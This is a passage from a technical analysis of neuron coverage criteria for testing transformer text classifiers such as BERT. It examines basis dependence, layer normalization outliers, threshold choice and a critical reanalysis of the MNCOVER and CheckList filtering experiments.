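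Values this uneven make coverage sensitive to the choice of axes. For example, a 768-coordinate vector whose squared values average 1 would cover only one coordinate at a threshold of 0.5 if that coordinate were positive and all the others were zero. After a random rotation, it would cover about 237 coordinates (31%).

But the model didn't depend on its axes. Elhage and colleagues rotated all the trained weights of a version whose normalization had a single gain and no mean subtraction, and the loss barely changed from its baseline of 3.02. They also trained models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers, and these performed as well as the original. They mainly suspected that the coordinates stood out because of Adam, the standard training algorithm, which scales the update of each weight separately and so treats the stored coordinates differently from other directions.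 *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, a follow-up on the forum LessWrong, trained a model with 12 million parameters on short stories and found that the difference between coordinates and other directions disappeared when plain stochastic gradient descent replaced Adam. This is good support for the explanation, though the model was very small.

A preference for certain axes could still be too weak to make coordinates useful units. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) measured this most directly in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*. They ran 627 sentences through 12 language models and matched each coordinate in one model to the most correlated coordinate in another. On sentences held out from the matching, the average correlation was 0.27. When they randomly rotated one of the models first, it fell only to 0.25. The drop occurred in every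 pair of models, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but random directions matched nearly as well as the original coordinates. The best rotation they found did much better than either.

The order was the same when they replaced the second model with linguistic features such as grammatical correctness, or with brain recordings from people reading the sentences. The preference was close to zero in untrained models and grew during training. On this evidence, coverage of the stream's own coordinates should be slightly more meaningful than coverage of random directions.

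Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, gives a more sceptical picture. Oskin trained text generators with the same depth and width as BERT-base, differing only in their random seed. Two of them represented concepts in sets of directions about 90 degrees from each other, no closer than unrelated sets. Oskin could also choose a random set of directions before training, and the model learned to use it with no loss of quality. These results are compatible with the small average preference for the axes that de Varda and colleagues measured, since a weak preference leaves most of the arrangement free. They also mean that we can infer little about coordinate 40 in one training run from a high value on coordinate 40 in another.

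None of these experiments used a BERT-style encoder, and BERT's gains could produce a stronger preference. A tester who still wants to count stream coordinates can check how much the axes matter. The tester can multiply the recorded vectors by several random orthogonal matrices and recalculate coverage each time, using new training ranges for KMNC and the boundary criteria. If the order of two test suites changes, their ranking depends on the axes and shouldn't decide which suite to use.

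### The same signal in several layers

Layer outputs have another weakness, which would remain even if every coordinate had a clear meaning. Each layer adds to what was already in the stream, so a value written early can appear in many later outputs. Suppose layer 1 writes a 2 to some coordinate and later layers barely change it. With a threshold of 0.5, this one event covers 12 units in a 12-layer model, while the same value written by layer 12 covers only one. Coverage therefore gives early layers more weight, which is unintended and unrelated to the event's importance.

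A coordinate's values can stay correlated across many layers. Suppose a coordinate starts with variance 1 and every layer adds an independent amount with variance 0.25 (both numbers are invented). Its values before and after the first layer have a correlation of 0.89, and after twelve layers the correlation with the starting value is still 0.5.

Measurements on BERT also indicate that much of a vector survives each step, although real models don't add independent noise. In *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021) split each attention block's output into a part from other positions and a part from the position's own input, then compared their lengths. In BERT-base, other positions contributed 18.8% on average. An estimate from attention weights alone would have been 97.1%, because it ignores the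 skip path. The share varied from 1.3% to 61.3%, so some tokens change far more than average. The analysis also leaves out the feed-forward network, which can change the vector further.

Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models*, studied the 9,984 coordinates that make up BERT-base's layer outputs and embeddings. They grouped coordinates whose values rose and fell together over about 44,000 tokens, then kept one at random from each group. They could drop 85% of the coordinates without reducing the average accuracy of classifiers trained on the rest. In a separate analysis with stricter grouping, about 95% of the groups stayed within one layer or adjacent layers.

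These figures show that 9,984 is a poor estimate of how many separate things a test suite can exercise. They don't show that 85% of the coordinates are copies, because the grouping behind that result was loose enough to combine coordinates with fairly weak correlations, and some of the redundancy is within a single layer, where the skip path cannot explain it. Kim and colleagues note that coverage criteria often treat neurons as independent when they are not. Criteria based on covariance, such as the one in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, consider the neurons of each layer together but don't address repetition between layers.

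The repetition is not perfect, because the directions that represent concepts change between layers. In Oskin's text generators, they turned by about 29 degrees from one layer to the next. Using a single rotation for each step predicted the new directions with an R² of 0.93, compared with 0.76 when assuming that they stayed the same. A signal therefore moves partly onto other coordinates as it passes through the layers. This reduces double counting, but the same coordinate can also represent different things at different depths.

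Ren and colleagues largely avoid direct double counting because they record each sublayer's output before it is added to the residual stream. Sekhon and colleagues count the full vectors after every layer, so their criterion double counts directly.

### Which units are left

| Unit | Can a rotation change its value without changing predictions? | Does the skip path carry its value into later layers' units? |
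|---|---|---|
| Layer outputs | Yes, though BERT needs extra skip-path matrices | Yes |
| Attention and feed-forward outputs before the addition | Yes, with the same condition | No |
| Queries, keys, values and head outputs | Yes, within each head | No |
| Attention weights | No | No |
| Feed-forward hidden units | No | No |

Neither objection applies to feed-forward hidden units or attention weights. Their values in neighbouring layers may still be correlated, since the layers receive similar vectors, but each layer computes them with its own weights (except in models such as ALBERT, whose layers share weights). Of these two kinds of unit, Ren and colleagues count only the hidden units and Sekhon and colleagues count only the attention weights, and each team combines them with other units in a single percentage. Reporting the two kinds separately, and leaving stream coordinates out of the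 total, would give a score that doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice of axes.

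## Layer normalization, outlier coordinates and the choice of threshold

BERT normalizes the output of every layer, which resets the scale at each token position. In the layer outputs that Sekhon and colleagues count, a coordinate therefore exceeds a threshold such as 0.75 when it is large relative to the other coordinates at the same position.

### What a threshold means after normalization

Let z_i = (u_i − μ) / σ be a coordinate after normalization but before the learned gain and bias. Whatever the input, the 768 coordinates satisfy:

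Σ z_i = 0 and Σ z_i² = 768

If every coordinate of u doubles, μ and σ double too and z stays the same. There is also a ceiling. A single coordinate is largest when all the others are equal, so if it has the value a, each of the others is −a/767, and:

a² + a²/767 = 768, so a = √767 ≈ 27.7

Because the sum of squares is fixed, one coordinate can grow only if others shrink. A coordinate at 20 accounts for 400 of the 768, which leaves the rest with a typical size of 0.69 instead of 1. If the others are roughly normally distributed, the share above 0.75 falls from 22.7% to about 13%, even though their values before normalization haven't changed.

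The learned gain and bias then change how large the normalized value z must be for a coordinate to exceed 0.75. *BERT Busters* (Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues, 2021) lists these parameters for BERT-base. The average gain is 0.83 in layer 7 and 0.63 in layer 12, and the average biases are just below zero. With these averages, a coordinate exceeds 0.75 when z is above 0.94 in layer 7 and above 1.21 in layer 12. If z is normally distributed, this happens at 17% of positions in layer 7 and 11% in layer 12, so the same threshold is stricter in the last layer.

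Some coordinates are much further from the average. In layer 11, coordinate 381 has a gain of 0.185 and a bias of 1.234, which keeps it above 0.75 unless z falls below −2.6, so almost any text will cover it. In layer 1, coordinate 308 has a gain of 0.343 and a bias of −1.325, so z would have to exceed 6 to cover it. In both cases, coverage depends mostly on the learned parameters rather than the tester's choice of inputs.

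Normalization also affects the feed-forward hidden units, because their input is a normalized vector. The length of z is always √768, so the input to a hidden unit depends only on the direction of z, and a larger residual stream doesn't make the unit more active.

### How quickly coverage saturates

A rough estimate shows how little text it takes to cover a normalized layer. Suppose that the values of z are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, and ignore the gain and bias. At each token, 22.7% of coordinates exceed 0.75. If one position is enough for coverage, a 20-token sentence covers:

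1 − 0.773²⁰ ≈ 99.4%

If values are averaged over positions instead, the sentence covers only about 0.04% of coordinates, or fewer than one in the layer. The average of 20 independent values has a standard deviation of 1/√20 ≈ 0.22, so the threshold of 0.75 is more than three standard deviations above zero.

The sum constraints make the coordinates slightly dependent, but this hardly matters with 768 of them. Independence between positions is a much worse assumption, because a coordinate often has similar values throughout a text. The next table adds an invented correlation of 0.3 between positions.

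| Coverage from one 20-token sentence at 0.75 | Independent positions | Correlation of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Any position | 99.4% | 88% |
| Average over positions | 0.04% | 10% |

A real test suite has thousands of sentences. With 5,000 independent sentences, counting a coordinate as covered if it exceeds the threshold at any position gives 100% coverage at every threshold in common use. Leaving half the coordinates uncovered would require a threshold of about 4.35. If each coordinate is instead averaged over the positions in a sentence, the expected coverage is 100% at a threshold of 0.5, 86% at 0.75 and 2% at 1.0. A small change in the threshold can therefore make a suite look complete or nearly useless. Real distributions have heavier tails and different means, so these figures illustrate the mechanism but don't predict BERT's scores.

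### A few coordinates are far larger than the rest

A normal distribution fits a few coordinates especially poorly. Kovaleva and colleagues called a coordinate an outlier if, in at least half the layers, its gain and bias in the layer's final normalization were both at least three standard deviations from that layer's mean. BERT-base had two outliers, coordinates 308 and 381. Up to 95% of the tokens in their text sample had abnormally large values in those coordinates.

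They then set the gains and biases of both coordinates to zero in all 12 layers, which changes 48 of about 110 million parameters. BERT's loss at predicting hidden words rose from 2.30 to 4.53, while disabling random pairs of other coordinates raised it only to 2.31. When they disabled the two outlier coordinates after training BERT to classify the sentiment of film reviews, accuracy fell by 20.8 percentage points from 92.5%. Accuracy fell by only 1.7 points when they disabled the coordinates before that training, so BERT can largely learn to do the task without them.

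Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, studied the same phenomenon using cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. They compared the similarities of random token pairs before and after removing the coordinate that contributed most. In layer 11 of BERT, the similarities without that coordinate explained only 4.6% of the variance in the originals. The most extreme case was in the final layer of XLNet, a related text model, where one coordinate had a mean of 180 while the others averaged −0.084 with a standard deviation of 0.77. A normalized value cannot exceed 27.7, so much of that mean must come from the learned gain or bias.

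Unlike Kovaleva and colleagues, Timkey and van Schijndel found that the coordinates that dominated similarity did not dominate the model's predictions, although the mismatch was smaller in BERT's final layer. The two results are compatible because Timkey and van Schijndel set one coordinate to zero in one of the last four layers at a time, whereas the large losses in *BERT Busters* came from disabling outliers throughout the model. Disabling them only in the last layer also did little harm in *BERT Busters*. For coverage, an outlier's effect on how a tester scores the other units matters more than its own contribution as one of 768 units.

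### Attention heads that do nothing

In *Quantizable Transformers*, Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023) trace these large values to attention heads that add almost nothing to a token's vector. They fine-tuned BERT-base on a sentence-comparison task and recorded feed-forward outputs in layers 10 and 11 more than six standard deviations from the mean. Over 97% of these occurred at full stops, commas and the separator token that BERT places at the end of a text. The most frequent outlier coordinate was number 180, which is not one of the two reported in *BERT Busters*, so which coordinates count as outliers depends on the definition and on what the tester records.

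Softmax makes the attention weights in each row add up to 1, so a head can't set them all to zero. It can still produce an output close to zero by putting nearly all its weight on a separator or comma whose value vector is close to zero. For the other weights to be nearly zero, the scores before softmax must differ widely. Layer normalization limits the size of the vectors from which the head computes those scores, so the previous feed-forward output must be very large in a few coordinates to produce the difference. Softmax weights never reach exactly zero, so training keeps increasing the values in these outlier coordinates.

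To test this explanation, they changed the softmax so that it could output exact zeros:

clipped weight = clip((1 − γ) · softmax(s) + γ, 0, 1)

With γ = −0.03, any weight below about 0.029 becomes zero. When BERT-base was trained from scratch with this change, the largest value in the attention layers' outputs fell from 735 to 20 on average, and perplexity, a measure of prediction error, improved slightly from 4.49 to 4.41. This is strong evidence that the outliers are not necessary for a good model. The method worked less well on a small OPT text generator, where it reduced the largest values but made the tails of the distribution heavier. Giving each head an explicit gate instead reduced both the largest values and the heaviness of the tails.

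More recent research, mostly on text generators, gives normalization a larger role. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) argues that outliers work together with normalization to rescale the other coordinates, much as in the example above, where a coordinate at 20 reduced the rest to 0.69. It also found that improving the attention mechanism doesn't always remove the outliers. In GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model, unneeded attention has a built-in alternative destination and no longer goes to real tokens, but some coordinates remain large at most tokens.

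*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that extreme values appear abruptly in one layer and links them to that layer's normalization and weights. If the same happened in BERT, a threshold that suits the layers before that one could be useless in the layers after it. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) connects these extreme values to BERT's outliers and mentions architectures without normalization as a proposed remedy. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, describes another remedy, which penalizes similarity between the start token and other tokens during training. This reduced extreme values in a speech-recognition model. Both remedies require a new model or new training, so they don't help someone testing an existing BERT classifier.

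### One outlier on a scale from 0 to 1

Pei and colleagues sometimes rescale each output v to (v − min) / (max − min), where min and max are the layer's smallest and largest outputs, so a single outlier sets one end of the scale. In the following example, the ordinary outputs are roughly standard normal and run from −3 to 3.

| Outlier | Scaled value of an output of 0 | Output needed to exceed 0.75 | Ordinary coordinates covered |
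|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 1.5 | 7% |
| 20 | 0.13 | 14.25 | 0% |
| −12 | 0.80 | −0.75 | 77% |

The ordinary coordinates are the same in all three rows. When the outlier is 20, none of them can be covered at a threshold of 0.75. When it is −12, zero and some negative outputs count as active.

Kovaleva and colleagues noticed that the copies of BERT-base distributed by Google and Hugging Face have outliers at different coordinates and with opposite signs. The two copies might classify text equally well, but they could have very different coverage after rescaling.

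For feed-forward hidden units, only large positive outputs can distort the scaling, because GELU never outputs less than −0.17. If the most active hidden unit in a layer outputs 8, any other unit has to exceed about 6 to pass a scaled threshold of 0.75.

It is unclear whether this problem affects the results of Ren and colleagues. Neither their definition of NC nor their description of the implementation mentions rescaling, which suggests they used unscaled values. Their scores don't confirm this. They report 99.9% coverage for BERT at a threshold of 0.5, which would require nearly every hidden unit to reach the middle of its layer's range on some text if they rescaled the values, or to have an average above 0.5 if they didn't. The second requirement is hard to reconcile with units that respond to only a few words.

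Anyone repeating the experiment should also check where the code reads the values. In Hugging Face's BERT, the module that contains W₂ also performs the residual addition and the normalization, so its output is a normalized vector. The unnormalized values that Ren and colleagues describe are the output of W₂ itself.

### Outliers stretch the ranges of KMNC

KMNC avoids the shared scale because Ma and colleagues measure a separate range for each neuron. It also removes the effect of the learned gain and bias, because a positive gain scales a coordinate's values and its section boundaries by the same factor, and a bias shifts both by the same amount.

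An outlier coordinate can have a wide training range that values from ordinary text only partly fill. Suppose that a coordinate lies between −3 and 3 on words and between 18 and 20 on full stops, and that the tester treats each position as a separate input. The training range is then −3 to 20. Dividing it into k = 100 sections makes each section 0.23 wide, so words can reach 27 sections and full stops can reach 9. Coverage of this coordinate cannot exceed 36%, however many ordinary texts the tester adds, because no values fall between 3 and 18.

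The boundary criteria also miss unusual values here. If an unusual word produces a value of 10, more than three times the highest value on any training word, NBC and SNAC still don't count it as out of range, because full stops reach 20. If the maximum is taken over positions, the word has no effect on the result, since any sentence with a full stop gives a value between 18 and 20.

Averages are sensitive to punctuation instead. If the coordinate is 19 on each full stop and zero elsewhere, a 40-token text averages 0.48 with one full stop and 1.43 with three. Splitting a long sentence into three could therefore cover the coordinate at a threshold of 0.75. Keeping separate ranges for words and for punctuation and special tokens would be better, although it adds units to the total.

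Ma and colleagues also proposed top-k neuron coverage, which needs no threshold or training range. It counts a neuron as covered if its output is among the k largest in its layer on at least one test. A positive outlier can distort this metric even more. If the same coordinate is the largest on every test, top-1 coverage of a 768-coordinate layer stays at 1/768, or 0.13%.

### Choosing a threshold

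Testers of larger language models have handled differences in scale by setting thresholds by hand. *evaluation setup*, a web page documenting coverage experiments on four text generators, lists NC thresholds of 0.1 for OPT-125M, 0.25 for Llama-2-7B-Chat, 0.75 for Pythia-12B and 50 for Gemma-2-27B-it. The experimenters chose the values that performed best because activation distributions differed so much between models. Separate thresholds are reasonable for following trends within one model, which was their aim, but the resulting percentages cannot be compared across models. Choosing a threshold for its results also risks making a criterion look more useful than it would be on new data.

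A more principled option is to standardize each coordinate with its own mean and standard deviation from the training data. Timkey and van Schijndel used this method to correct for outliers, and it brought cosine similarity closer to human judgments of word similarity. Standardizing is less reliable for setting a threshold when a coordinate's values fall into two groups. If a coordinate has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on 90% of tokens and equals 19 on the rest, its overall mean is 1.9 and its standard deviation is about 5.8. A threshold two standard deviations above the mean would be about 13.5, which almost none of the tokens in the larger group would reach.

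Percentiles avoid this if the tester calculates them from word positions only. With a threshold at its 99th percentile, each unit would exceed the threshold at about 1% of word positions, whatever its gain, bias or outliers. But that rate is far too high for a large suite, which would cover nearly every unit. A suite of 5,000 sentences with 20 tokens each has 100,000 tokens, so leaving about half the units uncovered would require a rate of roughly 1 in 144,000 tokens. Such a threshold is close to the highest value in a training set of similar size, which makes NC nearly the same as SNAC.

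Testers should therefore take the number of tokens into account when choosing a threshold, and compare suites only at equal token counts. Coverage is also sensitive to the neuron ranges. When Ma and colleagues widened each neuron's training range by half a standard deviation at both ends, the NBC of ordinary test images on one digit classifier fell from 9.1% to 0.7%. Plotting coverage over a range of thresholds or margins, rather than reporting a single percentage, would show whether one suite consistently has higher coverage than another.

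## Coverage of attention weights: mask neuron coverage

Attention weights avoid the problems with axes and scale that affect residual stream coordinates. Sekhon and colleagues made them the larger part of mask neuron coverage (MNCOVER), which appears to be the first coverage criterion designed for transformer text classifiers. They wanted to use it to remove redundant tests from the large suites that testers generate with the CheckList tool.

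### CheckList and its near-identical tests

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, introduced CheckList as a way to test language models without looking inside them. The tester lists capabilities the model should have, such as handling negation or typos, and writes up to three types of test for each:

- A minimum functionality test uses simple sentences with known labels. "The food is not poor." should count as positive or neutral.
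- An invariance test changes something that shouldn't matter, such as the name of a city in a tweet, and expects the same prediction.
- A directional expectation test makes a change with a known effect. Adding "You are lame." to a tweet should not make its predicted sentiment more positive.

These tests reveal weaknesses that overall accuracy does not. Ribeiro and colleagues trained BERT-base on SST-2, a dataset of film-review sentences. It reached 92.7% accuracy but failed on 84.8% of sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." RoBERTa, an encoder with the same design and an improved training method, failed on 7.2% of them.

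Testers usually generate the sentences from templates such as "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}." With ten negations, ten verbs and fifteen things, this template gives 1,500 sentences, many of which probably exercise the model in much the same way. CheckList has no method for deciding how many are enough. Sekhon and colleagues address this with a filter. Their example includes three similar sentences, two of which are "We like this food." and "I liked this aircraft." The filter keeps only one of the three because the others add no new internal activity, but it also keeps "The customer service was exceptional".

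### Bins for word vectors and attention weights

They count the coordinates of every layer's output as word-level units and the attention weights as attention-level units, both separately at each position. As in KMNC, they divide each unit's range on the training data into B sections, or bins. Let WB and AB be the total numbers of word-level and attention-level bins, and let AWB and AAB be the numbers that the tests reach. The basic criterion, COVER, is:

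COVER = (AWB + λ · AAB) / (WB + λ · AB)

The factor λ sets how much the attention bins contribute to the score. The printed formulas for AWB and AAB sum over a single input. For a whole test suite, each bin must be counted only once, no matter how many inputs reach it, or the score could exceed 1.

For BERT-base with a maximum length of 128, the number of attention-level units is:

128 × 128 × 12 × 12 = 2,359,296

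That is about 2.4 million, which the paper rounds to 2 million. Adding the 1,277,952 word-level units gives 3.6 million units, or 36.4 million bins at ten per unit. At λ = 1, attention weights account for 65% of the bins, and λ would have to be about 0.54 for the two kinds of unit to count equally. The example commands in the paper's code repository, QData's *MNCOVER* (2022), use ten bins for both kinds and set a parameter called alpha, presumably λ, to 1.

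One text puts each unit in at most one bin, so it can cover at most a tenth of all the bins. Short texts cover far less. "The food is not poor." has eight tokens, including the two markers BERT adds, so it fills 8 of the 128 positions and 64 of the 16,384 position pairs. If the tester excludes padding, a suite of only eight-token sentences cannot score above 2.4%, however varied the sentences are.

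### What softmax does to the bins

Because the attention weights in each row add up to 1, they cannot vary independently. A head that spreads its attention evenly over 128 positions gives each one a weight of 1/128, or about 0.008. At most one weight in a row can exceed 0.5, and at most nine can exceed 0.1.

If a tester divided the interval from 0 to 1 into ten equal bins, at least 119 of the 128 weights in every row would fall in the lowest bin. The upper five bins for each weight would fill slowly. A row has 5 × 128 = 640 of these upper bins, and each text can fill at most one, so covering them all would take at least 640 full-length texts.

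The length of the text would also affect which bins are covered. If a head weights every token equally, each weight is 0.125 in an eight-token sentence, which falls in the second bin, and 0.05 in a 20-token sentence, which falls in the first.

Sekhon and colleagues avoid some of this crowding by taking each weight's range from the training data, but that can give tiny changes too much importance. For example, if the weight from position 57 to position 3 in some head never exceeded 0.02 in training, its ten bins are at most 0.002 wide, and a change from 0.001 to 0.003 covers a new one. A change from 0.1 to 0.9 in a weight that ranges from 0 to 1 also covers just one new bin, although it changes the attended position's contribution to the head's output 400 times as much (assuming value vectors of equal length). Researchers also disagree about how well even large attention weights explain a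 model's predictions.

The example command that initializes coverage takes the name of a CheckList test and a subset size of 1,500, so these ranges may not come from the training data. This is worth checking before reusing the code.

### Learning which words and pairs to count

COVER treats every word alike, so a new attention weight between "the" and a comma counts as much as one between "not" and "bad". MNCOVER counts only the words and word pairs that matter to the model's predictions. It uses two masks of 0s and 1s, one with an entry for every word in the vocabulary and the other with an entry for every pair of words.

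To learn the masks, Sekhon and colleagues insert an extra layer between the word embeddings and the rest of the classifier. Let x_i be the embedding of word i, and N(i) the set of words in the text that the pair mask connects to it. The extra layer works in three steps:

1. It adds information from the connected words, using a learned matrix W: e′_i = x_i + ReLU((1/|N(i)|) · Σ_{j ∈ N(i)} x_j W)
2. It multiplies the result by the word's mask value m_i, so that a dropped word becomes a vector of zeros: z_i = m_i · e′_i
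3. It passes these vectors to the original classifier, whose own weights stay frozen.

During training, each mask entry is 1 with a learned probability. A standard method, the Gumbel-softmax trick, replaces the random yes-or-no choice with a smooth approximation, so that gradient descent can adjust the probabilities. The loss has four terms:

loss = cross-entropy(original prediction, new prediction) + β_s · |pair mask| + β_i · KL(word mask) + β_g · KL(pair mask)

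The first term penalizes changes in the prediction, and the second penalizes keeping many pairs. The last two measure how far the mask probabilities are from 50–50. All three β weights are 0.001. For one entry with probability p of being 1, the penalty is:

KL = ln 2 + p · ln p + (1 − p) · ln(1 − p)

This is zero at p = 0.5 and rises to 0.69 at both p = 0 and p = 1, so it does not favour dropping words. If a word has no effect on the prediction, it pulls that word's p towards 0.5. The second term pushes useless entries in the pair mask towards zero, but the word mask has no such term. The paper describes the masks used in testing as binary but gives no cut-off for converting probabilities to zeros and ones.

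With the extra layer, the classifiers gave the same label as the originals on 97.4% to 99.8% of test examples. The masks therefore preserve predictions, but so would masks that dropped almost nothing, and the paper doesn't report how many words or pairs the masks drop.

The pair mask may also be poorly suited to the tests. Over BERT's full vocabulary of 30,522 word pieces, it would have about 932 million entries, more than eight times the number of parameters in BERT-base. Training can provide evidence only about pairs that appear together in the training texts. The sentiment masks are learned from film reviews, but many CheckList sentences are about airlines, so a pair such as "cabin" and "crew" may rarely or never occur in the reviews.

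MNCOVER also masks each position according to its input word in every layer. By the middle of the network, the vector at a comma contains information from other words, but MNCOVER ignores that vector if the word mask drops commas.

Sekhon and colleagues justify the masks partly by the burden of tracking millions of neurons, but the masks don't reduce the number of units. Each unit belongs to a position, and an important word could appear at almost any position, so the tester still needs a record for nearly every bin. At one bit each, the 36.4 million bins take only about 4.5 megabytes.

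### A score with an unknown maximum

MNCOVER applies the masks to the numerator but not to the denominator:

MNCOVER = (masked AWB + λ · masked AAB) / (WB + λ · AB)

For example, the ten-token sentence "The film was not bad at all." reaches up to 99,840 word-level bins and 14,400 attention bins, which gives a COVER of 0.31% at λ = 1. If the masks keep only "film", "not" and "bad" and the nine ordered pairs among them (including each word with itself), the counts fall to 29,952 and 1,296, which gives an MNCOVER of 0.09%.

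MNCOVER cannot exceed COVER on the same suite, and it cannot reach 1 if some bins can be reached only through masked words or pairs. For example, the start marker always occupies position 1, so if the word mask drops it, none of the word-level units at that position can count.

An MNCOVER of 0.2 could therefore mean that a suite has reached a fifth of the bins the masks allow, or nearly all of them. This makes the score hard to use as a measure of whether testing is complete, but it doesn't affect the ranking of suites on one model with fixed masks, since they share the same denominator.

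### Filtering the CheckList suites

The main experiment used 23 CheckList sentiment tests, starting from a set of 1,500 cases. Sekhon and colleagues kept a case only if it raised coverage enough to pass a threshold, then compared the failure rate of the remaining cases with the original rate, using ten thresholds. They ran the experiment on BERT-base and RoBERTa-base, then repeated it for BERT with nine tests of 200 question pairs each. For the question pairs, the model was trained on MRPC, a different collection of paraphrases.

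| | BERT, sentiment | RoBERTa, sentiment | BERT, question pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction in suite size with MNCOVER | 63.6% | 63.0% | 88.9% |
| Change in failure rate, best of ten thresholds | +13.78 points | +7.29 points | +6.15 points |
| Change in failure rate, mean of ten thresholds | +1.55 points | −1.85 points | −0.33 points |
| The same mean with COVER | +1.10 points | −1.10 points | −0.96 points |

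The paper emphasizes the best-of-ten figures, and its abstract says that the filter retains failing tests. However, a tester must choose a threshold before knowing which one will give the highest failure rate, so the mean better indicates how the filter would perform in practice. By that measure, filtering lowered RoBERTa's failure rate on 16 of the 23 tests. For BERT, the median change was only +0.09 points. Three tests account for the whole average gain, and the other 20 changed by an average of −0.27 points.

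Two of those three tests, which change names and add negative phrases, also provide 59% of BERT's total best-of-ten gain. In the name test, 5.14% of the original cases failed. The paper reports a size reduction of 62.84% and a failure rate of 100% after filtering, but these two figures cannot describe the same suite. Even if the filter kept every failing case, failures would make up only 5.14 / 37.16 = 13.8% of the remaining cases. The 100% must come from a much smaller suite, perhaps one with only a few cases. The figures for added negative phrases have the same problem, so the headline 63% reduction in suite size and 13.78-point rise in failure rate should not be read as a single result.

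The results for the third test, with sentences of the form "I used to ... but now ...", may contain an error. After filtering with COVER, the best and mean failure rates are 53.30% and 46.27% for both BERT and RoBERTa. Such exact agreement is unlikely for models whose original failure rates were 29.87% and 52.73%. RoBERTa's results may have been put in the BERT table by mistake. Without this test, BERT's mean gain with MNCOVER would be 0.85 points instead of 1.55.

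Masking adds little. Compared with COVER, it improved the mean change by 0.45 points for BERT on sentiment and 0.63 points on question pairs, but worsened it by 0.75 points for RoBERTa. In all three settings, the best-of-ten figures differ by less than 0.7 points and the suite sizes by less than one percentage point. These results make it hard to justify the extra training needed to learn the masks.

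### The missing comparison with random filtering

Sekhon and colleagues did not compare their filter with random subsets of the same size. A random subset has, on average, the same failure rate as the full suite, and the filter's mean changes of +1.55, −1.85 and −0.33 points are all fairly close to zero.

However, choosing the best of several random subsets would produce an apparent gain. Suppose 10% of 1,500 cases fail and a tester draws ten independent random subsets. The highest failure rate among them will average about 1.6 percentage points above the original if each subset has 555 cases, and about 6 points above if each has 50. The paper doesn't list the suite size at each threshold, so readers can't tell how much of the reported gain comes from this effect.

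The claim that filtering retains failing tests also needs qualification. If a suite shrinks by 63% and its failure rate stays the same, it also loses 63% of its failing cases. One BERT test uses questions with the answer "no", such as "Do I think the pilot was fantastic? No." Originally, 1,278 of its 1,500 cases failed (85.2%). After an 83% reduction, even the highest failure rate, 86.2%, would leave only about 218 failing cases.

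Losing repeated failures may not matter, because one failing case may be enough to reveal a weakness. But random selection is also likely to find one. At the name test's original failure rate of 5.14%, a random sample of 100 cases has a 99.5% chance of including at least one failure. Coverage would be more valuable if it preserved rare failures, but it did not in one question-pair test, which changed the same location in both questions. In that test, 5% of the original 200 pairs failed. After filtering, none failed at any threshold, so a tester using the smaller suite would have missed the problem.

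Results from one trained copy of a model may not apply to another. Sekhon and colleagues report that RoBERTa failed 95.4% of cases on "simple negations: not negative". Ribeiro and colleagues report a failure rate of 2.6% on what appears to be the same test, also with RoBERTa-base trained on SST-2. The two papers' results for BERT are much closer, at 10.4% and 13.2%. The large gap for RoBERTa suggests a substantial difference in training or scoring, which a replication would need to explain.

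### Reaching the same coverage with fewer tests

A second experiment measured how many cases the filter could remove while maintaining coverage. Sekhon and colleagues applied the CheckList transformations to training examples and used five thresholds with RoBERTa. The caption to their graph lists average reductions that rise with the threshold:

| Minimum increase in coverage | Cases removed |
|---|---|
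| 0 | 28.83% |
| 0.0001 | 54.06% |
| 0.001 | 71.48% |
| 0.01 | 88.67% |
| 0.1 | 97.17% |

The main text gives 71.17% for the first threshold and 2.83% for the last. Each is 100% minus the caption's figure, so the text apparently reports the share of cases kept as the reduction. The caption must be right, because a stricter threshold should remove more cases.

At a threshold of zero, the filter removes only cases that add no coverage, so the smaller suite necessarily has the same coverage as the full one. The informative result is that 29% of the cases were redundant by this measure. At higher thresholds, the smaller suite may have lower coverage, because the filter also discards cases that make small contributions, and these can add up. These results do not show whether the discarded cases would have revealed different faults.

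The highest threshold may also help explain the 100% failure rates in the first experiment. If the filter removed 97% of 1,500 cases there too, only about 42 would remain. Some suites could be much smaller, and a suite with only one case has a failure rate of 100% if that case fails.

### Comparing benchmarks

Sekhon and colleagues also used MNCOVER to compare three test sets from Dynabench, a project in which people and models build benchmarks together. The task is to judge how one sentence relates to another, for example whether the second follows from the first. The test sets come from three rounds, A1 to A3, each harder than the last. Sekhon and colleagues measured coverage in RoBERTa-large, which has 24 layers, using ten bins and λ = 1.

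| Test set | MNCOVER |
|---|---|
| A1 | 0.175 |
| A2 | 0.179 |
| A3 | 0.181 |
| A1 and A2 | 0.182 |
| A1, A2 and A3 | 0.185 |

The scores for the separate rounds rise with difficulty, as expected if harder tests exercise more of the model. But the lowest and highest scores differ by only 0.006, and the paper doesn't estimate random variation or compare text lengths. Longer texts in the later rounds could produce the same order.

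The increase from combining the rounds is even weaker evidence that they contribute something new, because adding tests can't lower the score and most new texts will reach at least a few new bins. A fair control would add another 1,000 A1-type examples and check whether coverage rises by less than the 0.007 gained from A2.

They attribute the low scores to the size of the model, much of which may remain unexplored after 1,000 examples per round. But tripling the number of examples raised coverage only from 0.175 to 0.185, which suggests that many of the remaining bins may be unreachable, either because the texts are too short to fill every position or because the masks exclude them.

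### Choosing extra training data

In the final experiment, Sekhon and colleagues used coverage to choose new training examples for BERT. Their program applied two random changes at a time to a text, such as replacing a word with a synonym, altering a number or introducing a typo. It kept a new text that increased coverage and passed a similarity check against the original. Otherwise, it tried again, up to a fixed limit. They then retrained BERT with the new texts added.

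| Training data | Accuracy on SST-2 | Accuracy on QQP |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | 90.22% | 90.91% |
| With randomly chosen additions | 90.45% | 90.96% |
| With additions chosen by MNCOVER | 90.41% | 91.03% |

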